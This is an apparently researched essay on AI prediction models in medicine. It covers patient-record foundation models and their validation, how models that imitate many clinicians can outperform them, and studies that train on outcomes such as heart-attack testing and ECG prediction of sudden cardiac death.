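The newest model, which Nagarathnam and colleagues described in November 2026, comes from Epic itself, with co-authors at Stanford, Yale and other institutions. It has 4.3 billion parameters, and its dataset covers 191 million patients, including 49 million children. The dataset also adds blood pressure, weight, drug doses and recorded deaths. The AUC for readmission of adults rose from 0.772 to 0.799. For first diagnoses of six diseases in adults, the changes ranged from a 1.9% rise to a 1.7% fall, small enough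 to be chance. The average error in forecasting the length of hospital stays fell from 2.85 days to 2.77.

Predictions of test results improved much more. Average errors in predicting results after a change in diabetes or cholesterol treatment fell by 18% to 46%. For LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, the error fell from 24.3 to 19.8 milligrams per decilitre. The earlier models had sorted each test's results into ten equally common bands, so a slightly raised value and a dangerous one could share a token. The new model uses 30 bands, with finer divisions at the extremes. Nagarathnam and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the bands from the effects of the larger model and the other changes. Still, the gains were greatest where the records had become more detailed, and disease prediction barely changed even though the model was four times as large and trained on tens of millions more patients.

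The model can also predict death. Its AUC for death within 30 days was 0.942 for patients entering hospital and 0.821 for patients entering hospice care, where nearly everyone is already very ill. Deaths at home may be missing from the records, so the test probably counted some patients who had died as survivors.

The published comparison does not include heart disease and stroke after changes in cholesterol treatment, where the first models did worst. All the tests used past records, and Nagarathnam and colleagues say that prospective studies, which follow patients after the model has made its predictions, are still needed before routine use.

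### Delphi-2M in Britain and Denmark

Epic tested on patients from the same database it used for training. External validation is a harder test, in which researchers try an unchanged model on data from another place. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues did this in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025). They trained a model called Delphi-2M on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that links volunteers to their medical records, and tested it on data from 1.93 million Danes.

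Delphi-2M is far smaller than Curiosity, with 2.2 million parameters. In the researchers' scaling tests, this was about the best size for the amount of data. The model takes as input the age at which a person was first diagnosed with each disease, along with their sex, body mass, smoking and drinking. From these it estimates a daily rate for each of 1,256 diseases and for death, so it can simulate which event comes next and when.

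The model's average AUC for the next diagnosis was 0.76 on British participants kept out of training. The researchers calculated this within groups of the same sex and similar age, so the higher rate of illness among old people did not inflate the score. For predictions made ten years ahead, the average fell to 0.70. When the researchers simulated people's lives from the age of 60, about 17% of the model's diagnoses for the first year were correct, compared with 12% to 13% for predictions from age and sex alone. After twenty years, the model's figure was below 14%. The histories are informative about groups of people, but most of an individual's future can't be predicted from them.

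For the comparison between countries, the researchers left a year between the last record used and the diagnoses they tried to predict, which removed easy cases where one diagnosis follows another within weeks. The average AUC was 0.69 in Britain and 0.67 in Denmark. Diseases that were easier to predict in one country were usually easier to predict in the other (correlation 0.76).

The small drop is impressive because the two datasets differed in much more than their populations. The Danish data lacked information on body mass, smoking and alcohol. They came from hospitals, while the British data also included family doctors' records and participants' own reports. Older Danish diagnoses also had to be converted from a different coding system. The result suggests that Delphi-2M mostly learned how diseases follow one another rather than British record-keeping. But both countries are wealthy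 and have public health systems, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the model would work in places with very different medicine.

Shmatko and colleagues found that the model had learned some biases in the British data. UK Biobank recruited most participants between the ages of 40 and 70, so its records omit people who died before they could join and understate early deaths. Its volunteers are also richer and more often white than the British population. For some participants, one of the sources, such as hospital records, was missing. The model learned to treat any hospital diagnosis as a sign that others would follow. It predicted septicaemia, or blood poisoning, at eight times the rate for people who had other hospital records as for people who didn't. Part of that difference is real, because people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but part of it only reflects which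 records UK Biobank had obtained.

Delphi-2M predicted heart disease and dementia about as well as standard clinical risk scores did, and it predicted death better. For diabetes, its predictions from a patient's whole list of past diagnoses were less accurate than those from HbA1c, a single blood test that measures average glucose over recent months.

*Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues, 2026) describes HealthFormer, a model trained on only about 15,000 people but with 667 kinds of measurement, including sleep, gut bacteria and continuous glucose readings. When applied to UK Biobank, it improved on predictions from age, sex and body mass for 27 of 30 diseases and causes of death. It also did better than established clinical risk scores wherever the researchers compared them. The researchers fitted the last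 step of those predictions to UK Biobank's own outcomes, so the 15,000 people were not the only source of evidence. Even so, detailed data on relatively few people seems able to compete with sparse records of many more.

### The pause in NHS England's Foresight project

The most ambitious single-country project was Foresight, a patient-history model that researchers at University College London and King's College London began training on the records of 57 million people in England. NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), one of the research centres involved, reports that an earlier version ran in two groups of NHS hospitals. The national version ran entirely inside a secure NHS computing environment, and neither the patient data nor the model could leave it.

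NHS England paused the project within weeks of its public announcement in May 2025. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports that a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners had not known about the project. Family doctors had supplied the data for research on COVID-19, and the committee objected to using it to train an AI model. NHS England told Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that its data protection officer would review the matter.

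NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* lists the project as paused. The researchers released a paper on it in 2026, but medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) points out that the paper contains no results from the model. According to medConfidential, a privacy group that strongly opposes the project, the team had not asked before the pause for any results to be checked for release. Foresight therefore provides no public evidence about what a model can learn from almost an entire nation's records.

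Other British work has continued on a smaller scale. *SurvivEHR*, by Gadd, Gokhale and colleagues, describes a model trained on 7.6 billion events from 23 million primary-care patients.

### One hospital system's notes against general language models

Coded events leave out most of what doctors write. Language models can use the notes directly, but a general model may not need a hospital's own records, because its internet training data already included medical textbooks and journals.

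Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, tested this at NYU Langone Health in New York. They trained Lang1, a family of models with 100 million to 7 billion parameters, on 80 billion tokens from the hospital system's records mixed with 627 billion tokens from the internet. They evaluated the models on five tasks: predicting readmission, death within 30 days, length of stay and refusal of an insurance claim, and identifying a patient's other illnesses for medical coding.

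Neither the general models nor the specialised ones did well without further training, except at predicting death. On the other four tasks, their AUCs ranged from 0.366, which is worse than guessing, to 0.717. Training on billions of words of hospital notes was not enough to teach the models to forecast what would happen to patients.

The results changed after fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples of a particular task. The 1-billion-parameter Lang1 then had AUCs 3.64% to 6.75% higher than similarly fine-tuned general models up to 70 times larger. It also outperformed models up to 671 times larger that had not been fine-tuned, by 1.66% to 23.66%. The first comparison is fairer because all the models in it had been trained on labelled examples, and it indicates that the hospital's notes added something general models lacked. Lang1 also transferred to another health system,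 so its advantage was not just familiarity with NYU's writing habits.

General models look stronger in later work. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) adapted a 120-billion-parameter general model whose weights OpenAI had published. The researchers took notes from MIMIC-III, a research collection of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital, and turned them into training questions, with earlier notes as context and later notes providing the answers. They then used these questions to train a small add-on to the model. The adapted model did much better than the original and slightly better than GPT-5, which had no such training. The narrow lead over GPT-5 suggests that much of the necessary knowledge was available outside the hospital.

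Coded records show a similar pattern. *LLM Embeddings Match EHR Foundation Models* describes a method that translates medical codes into ordinary words, uses a general language model to convert the words into lists of numbers, and makes predictions from those numbers with a simpler model. The method matched a specialised patient-history model on the kind of records that model was built for. It did slightly better on records from elsewhere, which contained codes missing from the specialised model's fixed list. The general model took many hours to process data that the specialised one handled in minutes.

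These comparisons used different hospitals, tasks and amounts of training, so their results cannot be combined into one ranking. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and general models have improved since. The case for institutional records is strongest where a hospital can link its notes to what later happened to patients, because a general model cannot get those outcomes from textbooks.

### The few comparisons with doctors

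Curiosity was compared only with other models. Delphi-2M was also compared with the risk scores that doctors use, which is a more demanding standard, but a doctor can combine a score with what they learn from examining and talking to the patient.

In 2023, NYU Langone's researchers introduced NYUTron, a predecessor of Lang1, in the journal *Nature* and compared it with doctors. They gave six physicians 20 discharge summaries and asked which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. NYUTron identified 9 of the 11 patients who were readmitted, while the median physician identified about half. Both wrongly flagged 1 of the 9 patients who were not readmitted.

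NYUTron identified 82% of the readmitted patients, but there were only 11 of them, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 98%, and the test could not rule out that the model was no better than the typical physician. The test also compared the model with the median physician, not the best one. And the physicians had only the summaries, without the private information they would have had about their own patients.

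Even if a model predicted readmission much better than doctors, its advantage might not come from training on millions of patient histories. Hospital doctors rarely have to estimate that risk numerically or find out whether they were right, so by Kahneman and Klein's conditions for expertise, they have had little chance to become skilled at it. A model could outperform them after feedback on a few thousand patients.

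## How imitating many practitioners can surpass each of them

A model trained only on expert labels learns to predict what practitioners would say, but it can do better than they do. Some of their mistakes are haphazard, and a model that learns the general pattern of their judgments leaves those mistakes out. It will still copy the mistakes that most of them share.

### Copying one practitioner without the inconsistency

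The effect appears even when a formula imitates a single practitioner. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) compared 29 clinicians with formulas that each imitated one of them. He scored both by their correlation with the patients' actual diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The average clinician scored 0.28 and the average formula 0.31, and 86% of the formulas outscored the clinician they imitated. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only 123 of the 861 patients and tested them on the rest, 79% still did.

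An equation that Goldberg used shows where the gain comes from. It splits a clinician's accuracy, r, into two parts:

r = GES + C√(1 − E²)√(1 − S²)

S measures how closely a weighted sum of the test scores reproduces the clinician's judgments, and it averaged 0.77. E measures how closely the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, and it was 0.46. G is the correlation between the clinician's weighted sum and the best one, and it averaged 0.68. C measures anything useful the clinician noticed that a weighted sum misses, and it averaged 0.08. With these numbers, the first part comes to 0.24 and the second to 0.05.

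A formula applies the same weights every time, so S becomes 1 and the second part disappears, leaving GE, or 0.31. Replacing the average clinician with a formula therefore loses 0.05 of insight and gains 0.07 from consistency.

The clinicians' expertise lay in knowing which signs mattered and in which direction, and the particular weights they gave those signs added almost nothing to the formulas. Dawes reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that he and a colleague built 10,000 formulas with random weights, ensuring only that each test score counted in the right direction. On Goldberg's patients these averaged 0.30, almost the same as the formulas based on clinicians, and a formula with equal weights scored 0.34. Yu and Kuncel found the same for hiring in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (2020). Across three datasets covering 847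 people, random weights predicted managers' job performance better than expert assessors did, as long as the weights stayed the same for every candidate.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) reviewed 52 tasks, and formulas imitating people beat those people in 42 of them. The average gain in correlation was 0.07, but only 0.03 for experts and zero in medicine. Correcting for measurement error in 44 tasks raised the estimates to 0.23 overall and 0.35 in medicine. The benefit also depends on how the data are scaled. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and their formulas 72%. Goldberg then rescaled some lopsided financial ratios before fitting the formulas, and 72% of the formulas beat the officers they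 imitated.

In Goldberg's original study, the best clinician scored 0.39. The typical formula scored well below that, and averaging the judgments of all 29 clinicians gave 0.35. One formula reached 0.43, but nobody could have identified it without the patients' diagnoses.

### Transcendence and low-temperature sampling

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, set the higher standard. They say that a model transcends its sources if

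R(model) > max R(practitioner i)

where R is the average score on a set of test cases and the maximum runs over all the practitioners whose work the model imitates. The model has to beat the practitioner with the best overall score, but it need not beat every specialist on that specialist's own cases.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model that imitates practitioners exactly cannot surpass the best of them when every practitioner is equally likely to handle any case. If 60% of doctors would diagnose a patient with pneumonia and 40% with bronchitis, the model answers "pneumonia" 60% of the time. Its score is the average of the doctors' scores, which can't exceed the highest score in the group.

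The remedy is to favour the more common answer, which a language model does when its temperature setting is low. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability the model has learned to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a temperature of 0.25 raises the 60% chance of "pneumonia" to 84%, and a temperature near zero raises it to almost 100%. Low-temperature sampling therefore works like a vote among the practitioners in the training data.

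Voting can be very powerful. Suppose that 101 practitioners each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least 51 of them are right is

Σ C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101 − k), for k from 51 to 101

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k are right. The sum is about 0.98. The group is right 98% of the time although no member does better than 60%.

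Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, where a rating system measures skill independently of the players' opinions. They trained transformers on games from the website Lichess, giving each model only games between players below a certain rating. The models saw games as text, without a board or the rules, and were trained only to predict the next character. The researchers then played them against a chess engine set to three different strengths.

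| Highest-rated player in the training data | The model's rating at a temperature of 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 1,500 |
| 1,300 | About 1,500 |
| 1,500 | No higher than its players |

A player with a 500-point rating advantage would expect to score about 95% against an opponent, so the first model was far better than anyone it had learned from. Near a temperature of 1, the models showed no such advantage. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a key moment. If different players make different blunders, the vote removes them.

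The third model probably failed because the players it learned from made mistakes that were too similar. In common positions, their moves varied less than those of the weaker players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 plays like one rated 1,500 who makes random mistakes, but that random mistakes don't explain the difference between players rated 1,500 and 2,000. They also say their results offer no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

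### Three routes in a world of invented facts

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identify three ways an imitator can surpass its sources. It can average out their errors, as in chess, draw on whichever source knows the topic, or combine facts that different sources hold. To test these, they built a database of facts about fictional people and places, so that a language model could not already know the answers. They then trained the model on paragraphs by simulated experts that contained both true and false statements.

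In the test of averaging, each expert was right about 20% of the facts and wrong about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts was right more than 80% of the time at a temperature of zero, where it always gives its most likely answer. About 20 of the 100 experts know where a given person was born, but the other 80 name many different places, so the true birthplace is still the most common answer. On a yes-or-no question, the 80 would all give the same wrong answer and outnumber the 20 who are right. Averaging can therefore help more with an open question, such as which disease a patient has, than with whether a tumour is cancerous.

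#### Drawing on whoever knows the topic

Abreu and colleagues point out that people without expertise often share misconceptions, so a vote can't always correct them. A model can still learn the right answer if experts write more about what they know. For two experts, a and b, transcendence by exact imitation requires that

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

Here r_a(x) is a's expected score on case x, g(a|x) is the chance that a rather than b wrote the record of such a case, and E is the average over the test cases. In words, each expert must tend to write more of the records on the cases where they are better than the other.

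Suppose a dermatologist is right on 90% of skin cases and 50% of heart cases, while a cardiologist is right on 50% of skin cases and 90% of heart cases. If half the test cases are of each kind, both doctors score 70%. Suppose also that each doctor wrote 80% of the records in their own specialty and the other doctor wrote the rest. For each kind of case, the product in the formula is (0.9 − 0.5) × (0.8 − 0.2), or 0.24. A model that imitates the records exactly is right on 82% of each kind (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%). It beats both doctors overall, though each doctor is still better in their own specialty. If each had written half the records of both kinds, the product would be zero and the model would score 70%.

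Meeting the condition does not guarantee that the model will surpass each practitioner. If the dermatologist were better at both kinds of case and wrote most of both kinds of record, the product would be positive, but every answer copied from the cardiologist would lower the model's score.

In the experiment, each simulated expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in certain topics. With enough experts who mostly kept to what they knew, the model became almost perfect. People who contribute to institutional records probably often keep to what they know too. For example, family doctors refer unusual rashes to dermatologists, whose diagnoses then enter the record. This is less likely where whoever is on duty makes the entry.

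Combining everyone's labels into a single label before training can destroy this advantage. If 90 generalists and 10 dermatologists label the same rash, a majority vote will preserve any mistake that most of the generalists share. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) introduces a statistical method that uses labellers' backgrounds to remove careless labels while keeping consistent disagreements between groups. Models trained on the resulting labels did significantly better than models trained on conventionally combined ones. The method was designed for crowdsourced labels, but a hospital that records who made each diagnosis could use the same kind of information.

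#### Combining facts from different people

Combining facts proved hardest. One specialist may know that a drug lowers potassium, and another that low potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm, without either realizing that the drug can affect the heart. To test whether a model could make such connections, Abreu and colleagues trained a larger model on individual facts and on up to 80,000 examples that each linked two facts known to the same expert. They then asked it about links between facts that no single expert knew together.

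The model could recall almost all the individual facts but answered only 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which answers were common. Rewording the training paragraphs in varied ways raised the score to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised the score to over 60%, because the model could then look up one fact at a time. A model that predicts immediately from a patient's record may therefore miss connections it could make by reasoning in steps.

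None of the three routes covers discovering something that no source contained even in part, which Abreu and colleagues leave for future work. Imitation can therefore explain how a model covers more fields than any one person or becomes more accurate than the best person, but these experiments don't explain how it could find, in a retinal photograph, a sign of disease that no doctor had noticed.

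### When practitioners make the same mistakes

The majority vote of the 101 practitioners in the voting example was right 98% of the time because their errors were independent. Suppose instead that they share a mistaken belief that leads them all to the same wrong answer on a fifth of cases. The vote is always wrong on those cases, and adding another thousand practitioners with the same belief would not help. The vote is still right 98% of the time on the other cases, so its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 98%, or 78%. Each practitioner is now right 48% of the time, so the vote is still more accurate than any one of them, but it improves on them only in cases that the belief does not affect.

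Voting can even reduce accuracy. If a misleading symptom leaves each practitioner with only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of 101 will be right 2% of the time.

In *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024) found that combining British GPs' diagnoses by vote could raise or lower accuracy. They simulated groups of three to nine doctors who had independently diagnosed the same fictitious patients, and took each group's most common diagnosis. Voting improved accuracy in 8 of 9 written cases, where the average GP working without computer help was right 63% of the time. In cases with patients played by actors, the average was 48%, and voting reduced accuracy in 5 of 12. Voting helped most when the correct diagnosis was already the most common one and the doctors who missed it made different mistakes.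 Following the most experienced doctor in each group generally lowered accuracy.

Larger datasets show that doctors' errors often differ enough for pooling their diagnoses to help. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 40,762 diagnostic lists from physicians for 2,133 written cases. Individual physicians omitted the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, and groups of five did so in 22%. Some of that improvement may be due to longer lists, since a physician could enter as few as one diagnosis. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used cases from the same online platform and found that groups of nonspecialists outperformed individual specialists even in the specialists' own field.

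Beating the best member of a group is harder, as Goldberg's data had shown. The review *Making better decisions in groups* (2017) cites studies of skin and breast cancer in which the majority verdict of independent doctors was more accurate than the best doctor's. In *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (2018), which also covered MRI scans of the spine, pooling beat the best reader only when the readers were similarly skilled. When their skills differed too much, the weaker readers made the pooled result less accurate than the best reader's.

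The doctors in these experiments answered separately, but hospital records are seldom written that way. If an emergency doctor writes "pneumonia" and three colleagues copy it into their notes, the record contains four diagnoses but only one person's judgment. Doctors also learn from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines. Until the 1980s, most doctors attributed stomach ulcers to stress and excess acid, and a model trained on their notes would have repeated this with great confidence, although a bacterium causes many ulcers. Even moderate overlap in errors removes most of the benefit of averaging. By the formula used for repeated blood pressure readings, averaging numerical estimates from 101 practitioners whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 is about as accurate as averaging three independent estimates.

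Some misunderstandings are common throughout a profession. Suppose that 1 patient in 100 has a disease, and that a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 patients, the 10 with the disease will test positive, and so will 99 of the 990 healthy ones, so a positive result means only a 9% chance of disease. A doctor who forgets how rare the disease is may estimate the chance at 90%. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (2026) tested physicians and students on problems of this kind, and 70% of the physicians had scores that indicated misconceptions, compared with 73% of the students. All the doctors still in training had such scores, as did 53% of the specialists and senior doctors, though these percentages are rough because there were only 30 physicians. A model trained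 on risk estimates from such a group would probably learn the misconception, and more estimates of the same kind would reinforce it.

Comparing several models may not expose the problem. Zöller and colleagues also tested five language models, including GPT-4, and found that they agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when both were wrong. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026) found that on the five hardest questions, every model that erred gave the same wrong answer. With so few questions, the pattern may not hold generally, but models trained on the same hospital's records would probably be even more likely to share errors.

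A model can correct a shared mistake only if something in the records contradicts it. Dawes describes a study in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors noted features of each biopsy and rated how severe the disease was. Their ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived, and according to Kaufmann and Wittmann's figures, formulas that imitated the ratings did no better. But the features the doctors noted did predict survival once researchers fitted a formula to the survival times.

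## Learning from what happened instead of what experts said

The formula for Hodgkin's disease succeeded where the doctors' ratings failed because researchers had fitted it to survival times. Outcome labels like these can correct a mistake that a whole profession shares.

Suppose doctors believe that a certain kind of patient has a 5% chance of dying within a year, when the true figure is 15%. A model trained on their estimates will learn 5%, while a model trained on whether patients died will learn something close to 15%. The second model needs many cases, though, because each patient either dies or survives, and the risk can't be estimated from one such outcome.

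Doctors could correct themselves in the same way if they learned what became of their patients, but often they don't. They see the results of tests they order but may hear nothing after deciding against a test. Hospitals do little to provide the missing feedback. Zimolzak, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning to Enhance Electronic Detection of Diagnostic Errors*, call strategies for monitoring diagnostic errors underdeveloped. Programs can search records for possible errors, but they raise many false alarms, and someone has to read each flagged patient's record to check.

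### Testing for heart attacks in an emergency department

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, used linked records to find out which patients emergency doctors should have tested for a heart attack. They studied 246,265 visits between 2010 and 2015 at a large, highly ranked American hospital. The doctors had to decide who might have a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. A blockage can cause mild symptoms, such as nausea or a slight squeezing in the chest, but so can acid reflux or a strained muscle.

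The definitive test is catheterisation, in which a cardiologist puts an instrument into the arteries, injects dye and looks for a blockage on an X-ray. If there is one, the cardiologist can open it during the same procedure with a metal tube called a stent. Catheterisation costs tens of thousands of dollars and can damage the kidneys or cause a stroke. Doctors can start with a stress test, which monitors the heart during exercise. They ordered at least one of these tests at 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of the patients they tested received a stent or bypass surgery.

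The researchers trained a model to predict which tests would lead to treatment. It could use 16,405 pieces of information available when a patient arrived, including the main symptom, past diagnoses and two years of laboratory results. Treatment was a proxy for a blockage, so the outcome the model learned to predict still depended partly on a cardiologist's decision. But needless treatment would make the tests look more useful than they were, so it could not explain a finding that many tests were useless.

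#### Telling mistakes from better knowledge

When the model and a doctor disagree, either could be right, because the doctor can also see how the patient looks and hear what the patient says. Mullainathan and Obermeyer write X for the information in the records and Z for the information only the doctor observes. The true chance of a blockage is b(X, Z), and the doctor's estimate is h(X, Z). Testing is worthwhile when b(X, Z) is above a threshold t, which reflects the costs and dangers of the test and the benefits of treatment.

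A doctor who judges risk correctly but earns money from each test will use a threshold lower than t. That doctor will test too many people but will not miss anyone whose risk is above t. In this account, doctors who test too many low-risk patients and also miss high-risk ones must be misjudging the risk, so h differs from b.

The researchers used the model only to pick out groups of patients and then looked at what happened to them. If doctors tested a group and found hardly any blockages, they wasted the tests. If they left a group untested and many of its patients soon had heart trouble, they probably missed something. If the doctors had been acting on reliable information that the model lacked, the untested patients would have stayed well, whatever the model predicted.

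Checking outcomes was essential, because the model greatly overestimated the risk of patients whom doctors had not tested. It had learned from test results, which exist only for patients a doctor chose to test, a problem called selective labels. If its predictions were right, doctors had missed 2,738 positive results among high-risk patients in the held-out data, where they had found 266. Some patients also had an electrocardiogram, which doctors had seen and used well but the main model did not use. When the researchers added the electrocardiograms, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of these patients, including all the highest-risk patients whom doctors had not tested.

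#### Too many tests and too few

Even so, the doctors made both kinds of mistake. Among the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, about 1% needed treatment, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. Testing cost $1,352,466 per year of life saved in the lowest-risk fifth of patients and $46,017 in the highest-risk fifth. A hospital willing to pay up to $150,000 for a year of life could have dropped 62% of its tests. Testing as a whole looked like good value because the average cost was $89,714 per year of life saved.

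Doctors tested only 38.3% of the patients in the highest-risk group. Within 30 days, 8.3% of the untested patients in the top two of ten risk bands had died, developed a dangerous heart rhythm or received a late diagnosis of heart damage. Under widely used clinical rules, doctors should consider testing when the risk of such events reaches 2%.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer checked whether the doctors had recognised the danger but thought these patients too frail for treatment. They looked at untested patients who had not even had an electrocardiogram, which doctors give to anyone they suspect of heart trouble, however frail. In the highest-risk group, 4.3% of these patients had a serious event. Among those who had not had a troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, the figure was 6.6%. Both figures were lower than the 7.5% for all untested patients at that level of risk, so the doctors'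 private information helped them judge risk, but both were well above 2%.

More direct evidence came from a natural experiment. A patient's arrival time determines which staff they see, and some shifts test more patients than others. Triage nurses, who assess patients on arrival, may cause part of this variation, for example by telling the doctor that a patient with chest pain was sweating. Patients on high-testing and low-testing shifts were similar in age, sex, income and risk factors for heart disease. Across all patients, arriving on a shift that tested more had no detectable effect on health over the following year. But among the fifth of patients with the highest predicted risk, those who arrived on the highest-testing shifts were about a third less likely to die within a year than those on the lowest-testing shifts, a difference of about 2.5 percentage points.

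The size of this benefit is hard to take literally. In one of the study's examples, a high-risk patient who arrived on a Monday evening had a 16.8% chance of being tested on the shifts that tested least and a 19.9% chance on those that tested most. If three extra tests per 100 patients prevented two or three deaths, nearly every extra test saved a life. In another of the study's estimates, which captures more of the variation between shifts, the chance of a test rises from 5.8% to 32.3%. That would still be a large effect, with about one death prevented for every 11 extra tests.

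Staff on high-testing shifts may also have given heart patients better care in other ways. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that low-risk patients should then have benefited too, but better heart care would mostly help people with heart disease. The experiment also cannot show whether testing would help patients whom even the highest-testing shifts would have sent home untested. The finding that testing helps is more convincing than the estimate of how much it helps, because the deaths and late diagnoses among untested patients also suggest a benefit.

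#### Where the doctors went wrong

The doctors seem to have used too few of the available clues. The researchers built simpler models with different numbers of variables. The model that best predicted whom doctors would test had 49 variables, while the one that best predicted the test results had 224. Doctors weighted the 49 fairly sensibly and appeared to neglect the rest, most of which were weak signs that mattered only in combination. They also gave too much weight to chest pain, the textbook symptom, and too little to past laboratory results and vital signs. At the same predicted risk, they were 16 percentage points more likely to test a patient who complained of chest pain.

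Dawes and other earlier researchers argued that people judge in too complicated a way and that simple formulas do better. Here the more complicated model did better, which fits Kahneman and Klein's view that people find strong cues and miss weak ones. Its training data contained only 5,188 visits at which a doctor had ordered a test. At this hospital's rate of testing, a doctor who handled 50,000 emergency visits over a career would order about 1,450 tests, so the model learned from the test results of three or four such careers. It also learned from later heart problems among the far larger number of untested patients, feedback that doctors lack.

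The study did not compare the model with the hospital's best doctors. Doctors with more years of experience tested fewer people overall and matched their tests more closely to patients' risk, so some may have made far fewer mistakes. The same pattern of errors also appeared outside this hospital. In insurance claims from 4.4 million visits by older Americans, 52.6% of tests went to patients whose risk was too low to justify the cost, and doctors again failed to test many high-risk patients. The number of high-risk patients left untested is very uncertain, with estimates for the original hospital ranging from 15.6% to 99.5% of the number of patients it did test.

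### Patients' pain instead of radiologists' grades

Only the patient can report some outcomes, such as pain. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes a neural network that learned to predict a patient's level of pain from a knee X-ray. The researchers trained it on 2,877 people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it, and tested it on another 1,295. Radiologists usually grade the severity of arthritis on a scale that doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade, and earlier research had pointed to causes outside the knee, such as stress.

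The radiologists' grades accounted for only 9% of the difference in pain between Black patients and others, while the network's scores accounted for 43%. The X-rays therefore contained signs related to pain that the standard scale did not capture, and a model trained only to reproduce the grades would have missed them too. The network still relied partly on expert labels, because its training included 19 features that radiologists look for. Its scores also left most of the pain unexplained, accounting for 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grades. The researchers could not work out which features of the knee the network was using, so radiologists could not learn from it what they had been missing.

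### Predicting sudden death from an electrocardiogram

Obermeyer and Mullainathan overcame that problem in a later study of sudden cardiac death, an unexpected death from a heart-related cause within an hour. They found a warning sign that cardiologists could see for themselves. Sudden cardiac death kills up to 300,000 Americans a year (Dockrill, 2026, *Scientists Discover a Hidden Heart Signal That Can Predict Sudden Cardiac Death*). Most people whose hearts stop suddenly never reach a hospital, so a doctor who read a patient's electrocardiogram months earlier may never hear of the death.

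HCPLive (2026) quotes Obermeyer as saying of sudden cardiac death that "we have the cure for this problem". A surgeon can implant a defibrillator, a device that shocks the heart out of a dangerous rhythm, but it is hard to know who needs one. Cardiologists rely mainly on an ultrasound measurement called the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. Many people who die suddenly had a normal ejection fraction or never had the ultrasound, and most defibrillators implanted because of a low ejection fraction never fire.

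#### What the model found in Sweden

In June 2026 Obermeyer, Mullainathan and three colleagues published their study in *Nature*. They had matched more than 440,000 electrocardiograms from one region of Sweden to death certificates, and trained a standard type of network to predict from a ten-second tracing whether the patient would die suddenly within a year. "What is interesting is the data it's learned from," Obermeyer says in Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*.

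Even in a dataset this large, few tracings came before a sudden death. Code & Cure's *How Deep Learning Finds Hidden Clues In A Standard EKG*, a podcast by a doctor and an AI researcher, explains that the team made better use of those few by training the network on several related tasks at once. It learned to predict sudden cardiac death among all patients and, among those who died within a year, to distinguish sudden cardiac deaths from other deaths. For patients who had had an ultrasound, it also learned to predict whether their ejection fraction was low.

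Patient Care Online's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026) gives the published results for 119,541 held-out electrocardiograms from 35,885 patients under 80. The AUC was 0.872. The model flagged 2.2% of the sample as high risk, and this group had a 7.0% annual rate of sudden cardiac death. The rate was 4.6% among patients with a low ejection fraction, who made up 1.9% of the sample.

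The two methods mostly picked out different people, since 86.1% of the patients the model flagged were not known to have a low ejection fraction. Many had never had the ultrasound, so part of the model's advantage is that an electrocardiogram is cheap and almost everyone in hospital care gets one. But the model also identified high-risk patients among those whose ultrasound showed a normal ejection fraction. The patients it flagged in that group had a 6.4% rate of sudden cardiac death, higher than the rate among patients with a low ejection fraction.

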